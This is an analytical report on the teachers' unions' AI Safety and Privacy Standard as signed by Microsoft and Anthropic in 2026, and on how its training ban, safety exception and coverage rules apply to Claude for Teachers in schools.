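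In July, Anthropic directed districts that wanted central controls to its discounted nonprofit pricing. Phillips complained that this made oversight an "upsell", and the August offer removed the charge for now. Privacy advocates told Straight Arrow that companies often offer free access to make schools dependent on a product before selling them a contract. New York City alone has about 81,000 teachers, so even a modest price per teacher would come to a large sum. Bent said that his team had no revenue goals and that he hoped the teacher version would remain free, but this does not commit the company to keeping it free.

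The district's control over accounts reduces teachers' privacy. The main owner of a district's account can turn on a tool for reading or deleting any member's chats, files and projects. This helps the district meet FERPA's requirement of direct control over student records, but it also lets an employer read a teacher's unfinished lesson plans or a draft email about a difficult parent. The K-12 Terms restrict what Anthropic does with that material but leave the district's use of it to the district's own policies and labour contracts.

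### The AFT's planned standard

The AFT supported the launch. In Anthropic's announcement, Weingarten said the union had been working with the company on a "Gold Standard" for privacy and safety, and that it was important that Anthropic "is committing to these principles" in the new product. Anthropic described its commitment more cautiously, saying it was working with the union to "align our terms and privacy practices" with standards the AFT was still developing. Straight Arrow reported that the AFT also praised the limits on training and the decision to keep students out.

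Riley asked sarcastically whether a product that left teachers to anonymise their own data was what Weingarten meant by a gold standard. The union had not yet published its text, so outsiders could not check how closely the K-12 Terms matched it.

Customers could not enforce the statement about alignment either. Under the K-12 Terms, those terms and the documents they incorporate are the whole agreement between Anthropic and the customer. A teacher could therefore rely on the terms' ban on training, but not on a launch announcement's statement about a standard that did not yet exist. The AFT was not a party to the K-12 Terms. If Anthropic had trained on a teacher's files that August, any claim under the terms would have belonged to the teacher or her district, and the union could have done little more than protest.

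## From the Microsoft standard to Anthropic's signature, September to November 2026

Microsoft was the first company to sign the Standard. Its president, Brad Smith, signed on the morning of Labor Day, 7 September 2026, and Randi Weingarten signed for the Academy about five hours later. They presented the agreement in New York on 9 September with the UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew. Anthropic was still negotiating that week, and in the autumn it signed a text with the same title and version number.

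### How the text came about

In 2024 the AFT published nine principles for the use of technology in schools. By May 2026, according to Weingarten, the three companies that fund the Academy had accepted the main tenets of a stricter standard, but none had signed it. The AFT said the Microsoft agreement took "months of intense negotiations".

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft suggests that the unions gave ground too. Some of its headings are stricter than the clauses under them. Under "Annual Confirmation Required", for example, the company must provide a signed statement that it has not trained on school data, but only "upon request". An addendum exempts two Microsoft products, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, from a list of prohibited practices that includes taking voice prints. Both help students practise public speaking, which would be hard to do without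 analysing how they talk. Microsoft also signed without one of the required certificates, ISO 42001 for the management of AI systems. The agreement allows this if the company names a target date, and Microsoft named 31 December 2027.

These concessions look reasonable, because an exemption for two named products is easier to check than a strict rule that a company quietly interprets in its own favour. But they mean that Weingarten's description of the deal as "iron-clad" was slightly overstated.

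The Standard has ten principles, which a Microsoft fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement also summarises:

1. **Training:** the company may not train or improve AI models on school data, apart from the safety exception.
2. **Collection:** it collects only the data its product needs.
3. **Ownership:** schools and students own their data. The company may not sell it or use it for advertising, and schools control its export, retention and deletion.
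4. **Human oversight:** people review or approve the decisions that AI tools support. The company may not offer companion chatbots.
5. **Accountability:** the company holds independent certificates, reports data breaches within 72 hours and fixes violations.
6. **Security:** it encrypts data, limits who can see it and pays outsiders to test its defences.
7. **Families:** it publishes plain-language guides to its products.
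8. **Equity:** it makes products accessible, discloses where they work less well for some students and funds an independent study of this.
9. **Changes and exit:** schools get notice of important new features, can switch them off and can take their data to a competitor.
10. **After the contract:** the bans on training and on selling data are permanent.

Most of these terms would suit a contract for any school software, but the training ban and the rules on human oversight are written mainly for AI.

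### The school bans announced a week earlier

A week before the Microsoft announcement, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year AI moratorium in New York City's public schools, the country's largest school system, as Gioino reported. The moratorium stops students in elementary, middle and most high schools from using AI tools, according to Sparks. Los Angeles announced a moratorium on AI tools for students the same week, and both cities also cut screen time, K-12 Dive reported. More than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium on AI in schools that April.

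New York's moratorium and the Microsoft agreement address different problems, although the AFT said the agreement built on the moratorium. The moratorium keeps children away from AI products for a year. Weingarten defended it as a way to get back to teaching and learning without "cognitive offloading", or leaving the thinking to a machine. The Standard covers what companies do with data when a school uses AI, even if only the teachers use it. A New York teacher who asks Claude to sort her pupils into reading groups does not break a ban on student use, but the pupils' scores still need as much protection as they did before the moratorium.

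Mulgrew supported the ban and said that teachers already trained in AI should use the year to examine the products before the city even considered lifting it. If the city follows his advice, companies that sell AI tools for pupils will have a good reason to satisfy the UFT. Anthropic has less at stake because it does not let anyone under 18 use Claude.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stood in September

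Weingarten told reporters that the AFT was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that she wanted the Standard to become "an industry standard". She said both companies had "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon.

Anthropic responded warmly but did not say it would sign. Its spokesperson told Gioino that the company had been working with the AFT on "shaping a gold standard for safety and privacy". By its own account, Anthropic helped develop the rules it later accepted. Press coverage in November was simpler, with Sparks (2026), in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*, presenting the terms as safeguards "demanded by a teachers' union". Both accounts can be true, since a union can demand a contract and still let the other side comment on the drafts.

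OpenAI had not replied to Gioino's questions when her article appeared.

### What critics said

Sparks asked in the headline of her September article how ironclad the new protections were. She based her answer on research into re-identifying people in anonymised data and did not quote a privacy lawyer on the contract. That research is directly relevant to the permission to use Telemetry Data for product improvements.

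The definition of Telemetry Data partly addresses the concern. As re-identification gets easier, less data should qualify as telemetry, and the rest falls under the stricter rules. This works only if someone keeps checking whether the data still qualifies, and the company that holds the data is in the best position to do that.

The children's advocacy group Fairplay had broader objections. Its director, Josh Golin, praised the unions in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* but said they "should never have been in this position in the first place". He wanted industry-wide laws, enforced by state attorneys general and by lawsuits from families. Without them, he argued, the agreement puts "an unfair burden on schools", which are not equipped to carry out and enforce it. He also feared that politicians would take the agreement as a reason not to legislate, and said it avoided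 the main question of whether students should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants schools to pause all generative AI for five years.

The unions do not seem to have answered Golin directly, but Weingarten's other statements that week address many of the same issues. She called the agreement "a very important first step" and said the AFT would "keep fighting" for federal and state laws. She also backed the bans in New York and Los Angeles. The union and Fairplay therefore both want laws and think young children should not use AI at school. They disagree about older students, since the AFT would let them use AI under a teacher's supervision.

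They also differ over whether a contract makes a law less likely. The unions have the better case. Congress had not passed even the AI bills with bipartisan support, and President Trump and the industry were trying to stop states from passing their own rules. Leaving school data without these terms probably would not have sped up legislation. When Anthropic signed two months later, Weingarten still said she hoped to see the safeguards "embedded in law", according to Modan.

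Golin's point about the burden on schools is harder to answer. A regulator can open an investigation on its own initiative, but a contract helps a district only if somebody notices a breach and the district can afford to pursue it. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft states that it imposes no new duties on districts, which is fair to them but does not provide small districts with legal help. Whether students should use AI has little bearing on Claude for Teachers, which has no student accounts.

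### The announcement of 10 November

The AFT and the UFT announced Anthropic's agreement on Tuesday 10 November. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that the unions condensed the ten principles into three in the announcement: the company may use student data only for authorised educational purposes, educators remain responsible for important decisions about students, and schools and families get plain-language information about how the products work and where they fall short. The AFT added that the terms would apply automatically to districts already using Claude for Teachers.

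Weingarten said that guardrails on AI matter as much as the training the union gives teachers. She described the contract as a way to build a world in which technology can "never replace human judgment, relationships or responsibility". That goal is very broad for a privacy agreement, although the fourth principle addresses human judgment. As in September, she pointed to the "almost total absence" of AI regulation. Mulgrew said that teachers' unions were trying to hold AI companies accountable because the federal government had not, and that the UFT was heartened that Anthropic valued student privacy.

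Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the company wanted to protect and improve the work of teachers. "That is only possible if teachers, students and school systems trust us," she said. She promised that Anthropic would honour the agreements and build on them in its education work worldwide. Her promise about work outside the United States is only an intention, because the contract covers customers in the United States.

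The AFT also said that Anthropic had already committed to the principles and that the announcement formally put them into effect, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). This is largely right about training, which Anthropic's K-12 Terms had ruled out since July. In September, however, Weingarten still counted Anthropic among the companies that had not signed. The autumn agreement allowed a party other than Anthropic's own customers to hold the company to its commitments.

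### Who signed, and when

The announcement's title names the unions, but Anthropic's contract is with the Academy. The distinction makes little difference in practice. In the Microsoft copy, Weingarten signed for the Academy under her title as president of the AFT. That copy also gives the AFT, but not the UFT, some rights of its own, such as the right to remove a company from the Standard after a serious breach that the company has not fixed.

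One likely reason for using the Academy is that it can be a customer, which gave the union more to bargain with than if it had only wanted to protect other people's data. The Academy uses AI products in its courses, and under the Standard it counts as an EDU Customer when it licenses an educational product.

The contract nevertheless treats the Academy much like a school district. Its definition of the Academy includes "its students", although the Academy teaches adults. In the Microsoft copy, the Academy must complete a 25-step checklist before using a product, including settling consent for students and giving notices to families. Many of these steps make little sense for a teacher training centre but would be useful to a district. The drafters probably wanted a text that districts could copy, and the opening pages invite districts to adopt the same principles.

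The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic matches the Microsoft text word for word from the preamble to the opening of the first principle, except that "subprocessors" is one word in the Anthropic agreement and two in Microsoft's definition. Anthropic's copy has 29 pages and Microsoft's has 31, a difference that company-specific entries could easily explain. Microsoft's copy includes, for instance, most of a page on its role as a data processor and a table of its certificates that fills more than a page.

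The definitions match, so Anthropic took over wording that seems to have been written with Microsoft in mind. Both copies exclude general-purpose products for "productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud" and similar uses, which resembles part of Microsoft's catalogue. Anthropic's best-known product, Claude, is a general-purpose assistant, so the exclusion could matter a good deal for it too.

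The date of Anthropic's signature is less certain than Microsoft's. The file name of the signed copy on the AFT's website suggests 22 October 2026, 19 days before the announcement. This is weak evidence, since the date could also be that of a final draft. Modan reported that the agreement took effect on 10 November, but under the contract the principles apply "from the date signed". If Anthropic signed in October, its obligations to the Academy probably began then.

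A company has 90 days from the effective date to make the protections available to districts that ask for them. For Anthropic, that period ends on 20 January 2027 if the agreement took effect on 22 October, or on 8 February if it took effect on 10 November. The two-year term would end in October or November 2028 unless both sides renew it in writing. A district that wants the terms loses little by asking now, because a company can act before the deadline. Microsoft chose 1 November, about five weeks before its own deadline.

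### Whether the unions traded for free access

The dates make it unlikely that Anthropic's free software for teachers and its privacy contract with their union were a trade, although they came within four months of each other. Individual teachers could get Claude for Teachers free from July, and Anthropic offered it free to schools and districts in August. Both offers came before Anthropic signed the contract, and any verified school employee could apply, whether or not they belonged to the AFT.

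The contract does not support the idea either. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft contains no free licences, no payment for signing and no promise by the Academy to buy or promote a product. The Academy's own duties are modest, such as filling in forms about its use of each product and teaching educators not to let AI grade work without human review. No such exchange appears in the opening pages of Anthropic's copy.

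An informal exchange of favours is harder to rule out. Anthropic was helping to pay for the Academy, and Weingarten praised Claude for Teachers at its launch, when the company had promised only to align its terms with a standard that the union had not finished. Each side had reason to keep the other happy. But such an exchange would not amount to selling privacy terms for free accounts, and the AFT had been asking for such terms since before the product existed.

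A more practical concern is that the Academy may have to enforce the Standard against companies that help fund it. Losing Anthropic's small share would do little damage, but a dispute with Microsoft, the largest funder, would be a harder test of the Academy's independence.

### What each side gained

The unions gained terms that Anthropic cannot change alone, because the text Microsoft signed requires all parties to sign any amendment. The terms also protect union members' work, since Covered Data includes what educators produce with the product as well as what they enter about pupils. The same text requires the company to defend the Academy and the AFT if a school or user sues them over its product, and to pay any damages a court awards. This matters to the AFT because it is publicly vouching for commercial software.

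These gains have limits. A company can leave the agreement with 60 days' notice, though the bans on training and on selling data would still cover data it had already collected. The training ban also added little to the one already in the K-12 Terms.

Anthropic's main benefit is recognition. The contract calls the Standard a "seal of excellence" and bars vendors who cannot meet its requirements from serving the Academy. Eligibility is valuable because the Academy hopes to train so many teachers, although the contract does not oblige the Academy to teach anyone to use Claude. The seal may help Anthropic more with school districts. A district official choosing between several AI products, without time to study each company's terms, could reasonably prefer one whose maker has signed terms negotiated by a large teachers' union.

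For most of the principles, the seal shows that a company has made a promise, and officials should not mistake it for the result of an inspection. According to the preamble, the seal shows that a company "has met the Academy's highest standards", but Microsoft received it when one required certificate was still more than a year away. There is a real check on security, because a company has to document its certificates when it signs and every year afterwards.

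If Anthropic's copy follows Microsoft's, the company must also pay for an independent study of how well AI products used in schools serve different groups of students, and may not choose the researchers or delay publication. It must also keep a public page listing its certificates and any past security incidents that affected schools. The study could embarrass Anthropic, and the terms it wrote in July did not require one.

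### OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have signed the Standard as of early December 2026. The AFT's November announcement mentioned OpenAI only as a founding partner of the Academy. But the drafters clearly had the company in mind, because the Microsoft copy uses OpenAI's "ZDR API" as its example of zero data retention. It also has seven blanks for the names of further companies.

The preamble describes the Standard as an agreement with "any AI Provider that the Academy engages" to serve educators or students. Read strictly, this should include OpenAI if the Academy uses ChatGPT in its courses, as the AFT did at its San Antonio workshop in 2025. But the text sets no deadline for existing partners, so OpenAI can keep funding the Academy without signing. Until OpenAI signs, the Standard does not protect a class roster that a teacher moves from Claude to ChatGPT.

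## Which schools, teachers and products are covered

The agreement covers only certain products when certain customers use them. A teacher who uses Claude at school through her own account instead of her district's may not be covered.

### What counts as an educational product

The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic applies to "AI Provider Educational Products", which are services or features that use generative AI and are "primarily designed and marketed for use by students, educators and administrators". Users must log in to them under an agreement between an educational entity and the AI company.

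Claude for Teachers fits most of this easily, since Anthropic markets it to educators and built it around lesson planning and state standards. The word "and" could be read to mean that a covered product must also be for students, which would exclude Claude for Teachers. That reading is unconvincing because the product description form in the copy Microsoft signed lists "Educators only" as an option for intended users.

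The definition excludes general-purpose products, including tools for software development and "workplace-assistance", even if a school licenses them. Without this exclusion, a word processor with an AI feature might have to follow rules written for classrooms.

The exclusion is harder to apply to Claude for Teachers, because much of the package is the same Claude that Anthropic sells to everyone. According to Anthropic's set-up guide, a district gets the full Enterprise product, plus a teaching plugin and a connection to state standards and curricula. The agreement more plausibly covers the whole package than only those educational additions. The AFT's announcement named Claude for Teachers as the product, and covering only the additions would leave out the ordinary chat in which a teacher uploads her class roster. The preamble's guiding principle, to protect students, families and educators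 when in doubt, also favours the broader reading.

The agreement probably does not cover districts that bought an ordinary Team or Enterprise plan, because Anthropic did not design those plans mainly for education. Districts that took Anthropic's nonprofit pricing before August should check which product and terms they have.

### Which customers and whose data

An "EDU Customer" is an educational entity in the United States that licenses one of these products. Public and private schools can both qualify, and a university might too, although most of the text is about schools. Union membership does not affect whether an entity qualifies. The definition requires only a licence, so a district that uses Claude for Teachers free of charge can still be an EDU Customer, even though some passages refer to districts "purchasing" products.

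Pupils are protected through their school. Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so Student Data comes mainly from teachers, who type it, upload it or connect another program that holds it. A roster of 26 names and reading scores, for example, is Student Data even if no pupil has used Claude.

If the teacher deletes the names, the roster may no longer count as Student Data, but it is still Covered Data because it belongs to a teacher or school using the product. For covered customers, this fills the gap that FERPA leaves for rosters without names.

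### Do districts have to opt in?

The AFT's announcement and the contract differ on how a district gets the protections. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that, according to the AFT, they apply automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The contract, however, requires Anthropic to follow the ten principles for products it provides to a customer "who has opted in". Anthropic must also create a simple process for districts to request the protections, and then "work diligently" to add them to each district's agreement. The words "opted in" are hard to reconcile with automatic coverage, although districts that sign up later would need a request process anyway.

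The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft also suggests that schools choose whether to adopt the protections. Customers "may opt to include" the principles in their contracts, and a school can enforce the protections once its own contract incorporates them. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describes the Standard as allowing any school to incorporate the protections, and Fortune (2026) described the remedies as belonging to "districts that sign on". According to the summary of Sparks's article on the November deal, Anthropic "will allow districts more contract protections", which also suggests a choice.

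Anthropic's own documents do not support automatic coverage. In late November its set-up guide still listed three documents for a public district to accept: the K-12 Terms, the DPA and the Public Sector Addendum. Neither the guide nor Anthropic's help page on data and terms mentioned the Standard, and Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* did not include it among the documents that make up the customer agreement. Anthropic updated its July launch announcement on 13 November, three days after the unions announced the deal, but left in a probably outdated sentence about working with the AFT on standards the union was still "developing". In her published remarks on the deal for Anthropic, Elizabeth Kelly did not say whether districts have to request the Standard.

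A public district may also have to agree in writing before the Standard is added to its contract. Anthropic's Public Sector Addendum requires written agreement from both sides for any material change during the current order term, and a change to the customer's rights counts as material. New privacy rights seem to qualify, even if they benefit the district.

The AFT's statement still deserves some weight, because the union negotiated the deal and may know of a commitment that Anthropic has not put in its public terms. Anthropic could have promised to treat every existing district as if it had opted in. Anthropic's copy could include that promise in the addendum, where Microsoft's copy lists its product exemptions.

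On the published evidence, though, a district should assume it has to opt in before it can enforce the Standard under its own contract. If districts do have to opt in, the number of schools that could enforce the terms on 10 November may have been close to zero, although the AFT claims they are enforceable in "thousands" of schools.

### The 90-day deadline

Anthropic has 90 days to make the protections available on request. That period ends on 8 February 2027, counting from the effective date that Modan reported, or on 20 January 2027 if Anthropic signed in October. In either case, the lack of a request page in late November was not a breach.

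The deadline applies to Anthropic, so a district can make its request at any time, including after February. The contract sets no date for Anthropic to finish changing a particular district's agreement, so a district that wants the terms in place for the next school year has reason to ask early.

Anthropic can put the Standard's protections in a district's existing privacy agreement or an addendum, without copying the Standard word for word. Under the Microsoft-signed text, the result must "meet or exceed" the Standard's substantive protections. This flexibility should make the process quicker, but two districts could end up with different wording. A district's lawyer should compare the draft with the Standard and make sure the draft states which document prevails if they conflict. The lawyer should also make sure it names the products it covers, because the parties could disagree about what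 the general definition includes.

Until Anthropic publishes a request process, districts can ask through its support team or their Anthropic account team contact, if they have one. They can also write to the address for formal notices in the K-12 Terms, which would leave a clear record of the request.

### Four ways a teacher might use Claude

The table applies the definitions to four common cases.

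| How the teacher uses Claude | Do the K-12 Terms apply? | Does the Standard apply? | Basis for the answer on the Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Teachers, in an account her district manages | Yes | Yes, once the district opts in | Inference from the contract; the AFT says coverage is automatic |
| Claude for Teachers, after signing up alone | Yes | Probably not | Inference from the definitions |
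| A personal Free, Pro or Max account | No | No | Follows closely from the definitions |
| Claude Code or Cowork inside Claude for Teachers | Yes | Probably, if her district manages the account and has opted in | Inference; the general-purpose exclusion might apply |

**An account managed by the district** is the clearest case for coverage. The district is an educational entity, it has an agreement with Anthropic, and its teachers log in to a product made for educators. The only real doubt is whether the district has to opt in. A teacher probably can't do that for the district, so she would have to ask an administrator whether the district has opted in.

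The K-12 Terms allow an individual teacher to be the customer, but the Standard requires an agreement with an "educational entity", and a teacher is not one in any ordinary sense. The same software can therefore be a covered product in a district's account but not in the account of a teacher who signed up alone. Even the AFT's claim of automatic coverage, as reported, concerns agreements with districts.

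For an AFT member who signed up in July, protection against training comes from the K-12 Terms. Anthropic can change those terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, but it cannot change the Standard unilaterally. The member may therefore get less from her union's contract than a non-member whose district has opted in.

She might gain coverage in two ways. A teacher with authority to bind her school can accept the K-12 Terms for it, which makes the school the customer, and the school could then request the Standard. Or her district could set up its own organisation and move her account into it, as Anthropic has allowed since August. Under the K-12 Terms, a school's separate written agreement with Anthropic governs the company's relationship with the school's teachers. That clause might extend the district's protections to her before her account moves, but the help page applies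 the district's terms only to use "within that organization". She would be safer not relying on those protections until the move.

A teacher who uses a personal Claude Free, Pro or Max account has an individual contract with Anthropic under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), even if the teacher uploads a class roster. The K-12 Terms expressly exclude consumer use, and the Standard does not apply because there is no educational customer and the product is for general use.

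A district can reduce this risk but cannot remove it. Once it has verified its email domain, nobody can create a new personal Claude account with a district address, but a teacher can still use an account with a private address. Teachers who have both kinds of account need to check which one is open before they upload anything about a pupil.

The agents Claude Code and Cowork are the hardest products to classify. Claude Code is a software development tool and Cowork helps with office work, so both resemble products in the general-purpose exclusion. Anthropic also offers both outside education. A court that looked at each tool separately could well find that neither was "primarily designed" for schools.

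Anthropic includes both Cowork and Claude Code in Claude for Teachers and advertises them with classroom examples, such as reviewing exit tickets each day. The contract's definition covers "features" as well as whole services. The contract also defines "Agentic or Action-Taking Feature", so the drafters expected some covered products to act on a user's behalf. Coverage is therefore more likely than not when a teacher uses either agent in a district account that has opted in. The case for coverage is stronger for using Cowork to sort exit tickets than for using Claude Code to write a program for the school office.

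Whether Code and Cowork are covered affects how much control a school has. Under the Microsoft-signed text, a covered product's agents may run only with the school's explicit approval, limited permissions, human oversight and a complete log of what they do. Administrators of district accounts can already choose which features teachers get, but the Standard would make such controls a contractual duty. That is a good reason for a district to name Code and Cowork in its agreement.

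### Connected tools from other companies

The agreement also covers companies that work for Anthropic, because its definition of "AI Provider" includes affiliates, contractors and subprocessors, which are outside companies that handle data for Anthropic. But the K-12 Terms treat products that a teacher chooses to connect to Claude as third-party features for which Anthropic is not responsible, and the training ban in the Microsoft-signed text does not extend to outside models that users bring in themselves.

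Several of the tools Anthropic offers to connect to Claude may hold information about pupils. TeachFX gives teachers feedback based on what people say in their classrooms, and Snorkl reports on student progress. If a teacher brings a TeachFX report into Claude, Anthropic's terms govern the copy in Claude. TeachFX's own terms with the teacher or school govern what it may do with the classroom recording.

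The same problem arises if a school buys a tutoring app that another company has built on Claude. Pupils would be using Anthropic's model, but the school's contract would be with the app's maker. The school would probably not be Anthropic's EDU Customer, so it would need to get equivalent promises from the app's maker.

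## Whether school data may train Claude

Anthropic may not train Claude on data from the schools the agreement covers. The only exception is for safety and security work, and lawyers could disagree about what that exception covers. Technical records such as error logs have less protection once Anthropic has removed everything that could identify a person.

### What the ban covers

Anthropic may not use Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model" under Principle 1 of its agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Benchmarking means testing models on the same tasks to compare them.

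Claude can use the fifth-grade teacher's roster of 26 names and reading scores to sort her pupils into groups, because that is the service she asked for. Anthropic would break the Standard's ban if it added the roster to Claude's training text. It would also break the ban if it kept the roster as a test and ran each new version of Claude on it to see which one made the best groups. The test would not change any weights, but engineers keep the changes that raise a model's score, so a ban on training alone would still let Anthropic use school data to improve Claude.

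The ban also covers Claude's replies. A company can train a small model on a larger model's answers, but Anthropic may not use the reading groups Claude suggests to the teacher in this way. It also may not use what the Standard calls "behavioral signals". For example, if the teacher rejects the groups and asks again, her retry is a sign that the first answer was poor, and a company could train a model to avoid similar answers.

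Anthropic's own terms leave some doubt about whether it may train on a conversation after a teacher presses thumbs-down. The Standard does not allow it, because Principle 1 has no exception for replies that teachers rate.

The definition of training is unusually broad. It includes any use of data that alters a model's "behaviors", even if the weights stay the same. The drafters probably meant lasting changes that affect other customers. For example, it would probably count as training if Anthropic studied school conversations and then rewrote the standing instructions it gives Claude before a chat begins. They can't have meant to ban memory under the school's control, since other parts of the Standard allow it. Read literally, though, the definition would stop Claude from remembering the reading groups next week, because saved notes change how it answers.

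### Copies without names and invented data

The agreement's training ban still applies after names are removed: "De-identification is not a loophole". Anthropic could not train on the scores in the roster even if it deleted all 26 names, nor could it train on average scores from a thousand rosters.

This makes the ban easier to apply than a privacy rule that protects only identifiable people. Under such a rule, a school and a company could argue about whether someone could still link a score to a child. As Sparks describes, AI tools may be able to make that link by combining details from several documents. Under Principle 1, the school would only have to show that the data came from its account.

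A company could also try to get around a ban by using synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data. It could have a model write 10,000 rosters like the teacher's, delete hers and train on the imitations. Some imitations might keep revealing details, such as the one pupil who reads four grades above her classmates. The agreement therefore prohibits synthetic data that a company has "created from, seeded with, tuned on" Covered Data. Seeding means giving the generator a real example to start from, and tuning means adjusting it until its output resembles real examples.

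Anthropic can still ask Claude to invent a class without using real student data and train on the result. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft explicitly allows this, as long as nobody could reasonably link the invented data to a real student, educator or school. An outsider would struggle to tell from the finished data whether the company had started with a real roster, so anyone checking compliance will need the company's records of how it made the data.

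The ban on using aggregated data could also affect how Anthropic studies its products. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that uses AI assistants to find general patterns in millions of conversations. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the research version leaves out private details and reports a pattern only when enough users share it. If the system found from covered schools' conversations that teachers often reject Claude's reading groups, Anthropic could not use that finding to improve Claude, no matter how many schools' data it had combined.

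Anthropic has excluded comparable customers from at least two such studies. The 2024 research excluded users of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, on which Claude for Teachers runs. A 2026 pilot, in which Anthropic studied conversations for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also excluded them. But both studies used conversations from before Claude for Teachers existed, and the help page on Clio does not mention the exclusion. A district could ask Anthropic whether the exclusion still applies.

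### Older data, subcontractors and the end of the contract

The Microsoft-signed text applies the ban to data a company collected before signing. The company may not start training on old school files, but it doesn't have to undo training already done, which would usually mean retraining the model from scratch. This rule should matter little for Claude for Teachers, because Anthropic's own terms have barred training since the product's launch. It is most likely to make a difference for conversations that teachers rated between July and the day Anthropic signed.

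The ban probably doesn't protect a roster that a teacher uploaded to her personal Claude account last spring. The definition of Student Data is broad enough to include the roster, but the Standard does not cover personal accounts.

Principle 1 also extends the ban to the company's subsidiaries, subprocessors and "third-party partners". A contract can't directly bind businesses that never signed it, so Anthropic has to include the ban in its own contracts with them. The Microsoft-signed text makes an AI company fully liable if a subprocessor breaks the rules, but it includes no such term for partners that are not subprocessors. A district could ask Anthropic whether any such partner receives school data.

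The ban has no end date, and the Microsoft-signed text repeats this in three of its ten principles. A permanent ban is useful because copies of data can outlast a contract, for example in backups or safety investigations. If Anthropic still had the roster in ten years, when the pupils were adults, it could not train on it.

### The safety exception

Suppose the teacher pastes in a pupil's essay that suggests he may hurt himself and asks Claude how to talk to him, and Anthropic's software flags the message. The drafters included the Narrow Safety and Security Exception so that Principle 1 would not stop a company from detecting that a child was in danger. Anthropic's copy refers to the exception by name, and the Microsoft-signed text sets out its conditions.

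The company may process Covered Data when reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or deal with "harm to users" or threats to the product's security. The examples include grooming, bullying and unauthorised access.

The words "harm to users" fit the essay badly. In Claude for Teachers, the user is the teacher, and the pupil has no account. Anthropic's response procedures for suicide risk similarly refer to "user safety concerns". On a strict reading, the exception would protect the teacher but not the pupil. That would be odd, since grooming and bullying are on the list mainly to protect children, and the Standard's guiding principle is to protect students when in doubt. Scanning the essay is therefore probably allowed, but the drafters should have written "users or students".

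The company may use the flagged essay only for the safety purpose. It may not add the essay to a profile of the pupil or use it for advertising or to develop an unrelated product. It also has to process as little data as it reasonably can. If one paragraph triggered the alert, the reviewer might not need the rest, and a classifier rarely needs the pupil's name.

The exception doesn't set a fixed time limit for keeping flagged data. Anthropic may keep it for as long as the safety purpose or the law reasonably requires, and then must delete or de-identify it. If Anthropic de-identifies the data, the training ban still applies. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it keeps business customers' chats for up to two years if its software flags them as breaking its usage policy. Asking how to help a distressed child doesn't obviously break any policy, so Anthropic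 would need a good reason to keep a teacher's conversation about this for that long.

The company also has to keep records of what it processed under the exception, why, for how long and with what safeguards. It must make them available for review, subject to reasonable limits for confidentiality, security and legal privilege. It would make little sense for a company to argue that the clause's opening words, "Upon request", let it wait for a request before it starts keeping records, because nobody can reliably document past processing that they didn't record at the time.

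The company holds most of the evidence about its safety processing. In an ordinary contract dispute, the party that alleges a breach has to prove it, and a school could hardly do that without access to Anthropic's systems. The Microsoft-signed text therefore puts the burden on the company to prove that its processing met every condition. It also requires the exception to be interpreted narrowly.

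### Improving a safety classifier

Under the exception, Anthropic can scan the essay and also use it to evaluate or improve a specific safety classifier. There is a good case for allowing this, because a classifier trained mostly on adults' messages may miss the way a ten-year-old describes distress, and examples from schools could help it recognise more children at risk. The privacy risk is also smaller than in training Claude, because a classifier that produces only a score can't reproduce a pupil's essay in reply to a stranger.

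But classifiers also have to learn from harmless text. Without it, they might flag book reports on *Romeo and Juliet*. A company could therefore claim that almost any school conversation, including a request to sort pupils into reading groups, would help its safety work.

The requirement to use the minimum necessary data should prevent this. Anthropic can invent harmless book reports or use published ones, so it would have trouble showing that it needed real pupils' work. It would have a better argument for using a real essay that its classifier had missed, especially if invented examples had failed to fix the problem.

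### Whether the exception extends to Claude itself

It is less clear whether Anthropic could train Claude itself on the flagged essay. Under the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft, a company may build safety functions into "a broader model, system, or product", but the exception does not permit training a "general-purpose or generative AI model" on Covered Data, except to the limited extent that the company is improving "a specific safety or security classifier, safeguard, or functionality". Claude is a general-purpose, generative model that has safety functions.

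A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that Claude's response to a message about suicide is one of these functions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the model learns to decline harmful requests and to discuss sensitive topics with care, so part of the safety work takes place in Claude's training. According to *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic's Safeguards team leads the work on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. The lawyer could add that the words "safeguard, or functionality" would be pointless if the drafters had meant only classifiers. On this reading, Anthropic could train Claude on the essay to make it better at helping the next teacher, and many parents might approve.

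The argument against this is that Claude uses largely the same weights to discuss self-harm, plan lessons and write software. Training those weights on the essay would change the general-purpose model for every customer, and Anthropic could not confine the change to one function. The exception separately bars "general model training or improvement". On request, a senior officer must also confirm each year that no "learnings" have crossed from safety systems into any other model or product. The officer could hardly sign this after Claude had learned from the essay, unless Anthropic counted Claude itself as a safety system, in which case the confirmation would mean very little.

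On this stricter reading, the permission to build safety functions into a broader model is still useful. Engineers can attach a small classifier to Claude that takes the model's internal calculations as input, and train only the classifier's weights. School data can then improve a safety function that is part of the broader model without changing Claude's answers about fractions.

The stricter reading is better, mainly because the text requires a narrow interpretation. A workable test would be that the exception should not apply if the training changed any weights Claude uses to write its ordinary replies. The Standard doesn't contain this test, however, and a company could reasonably cite the word "functionality" to argue for a broader exception. A district that wants certainty could add the test to its own agreement.

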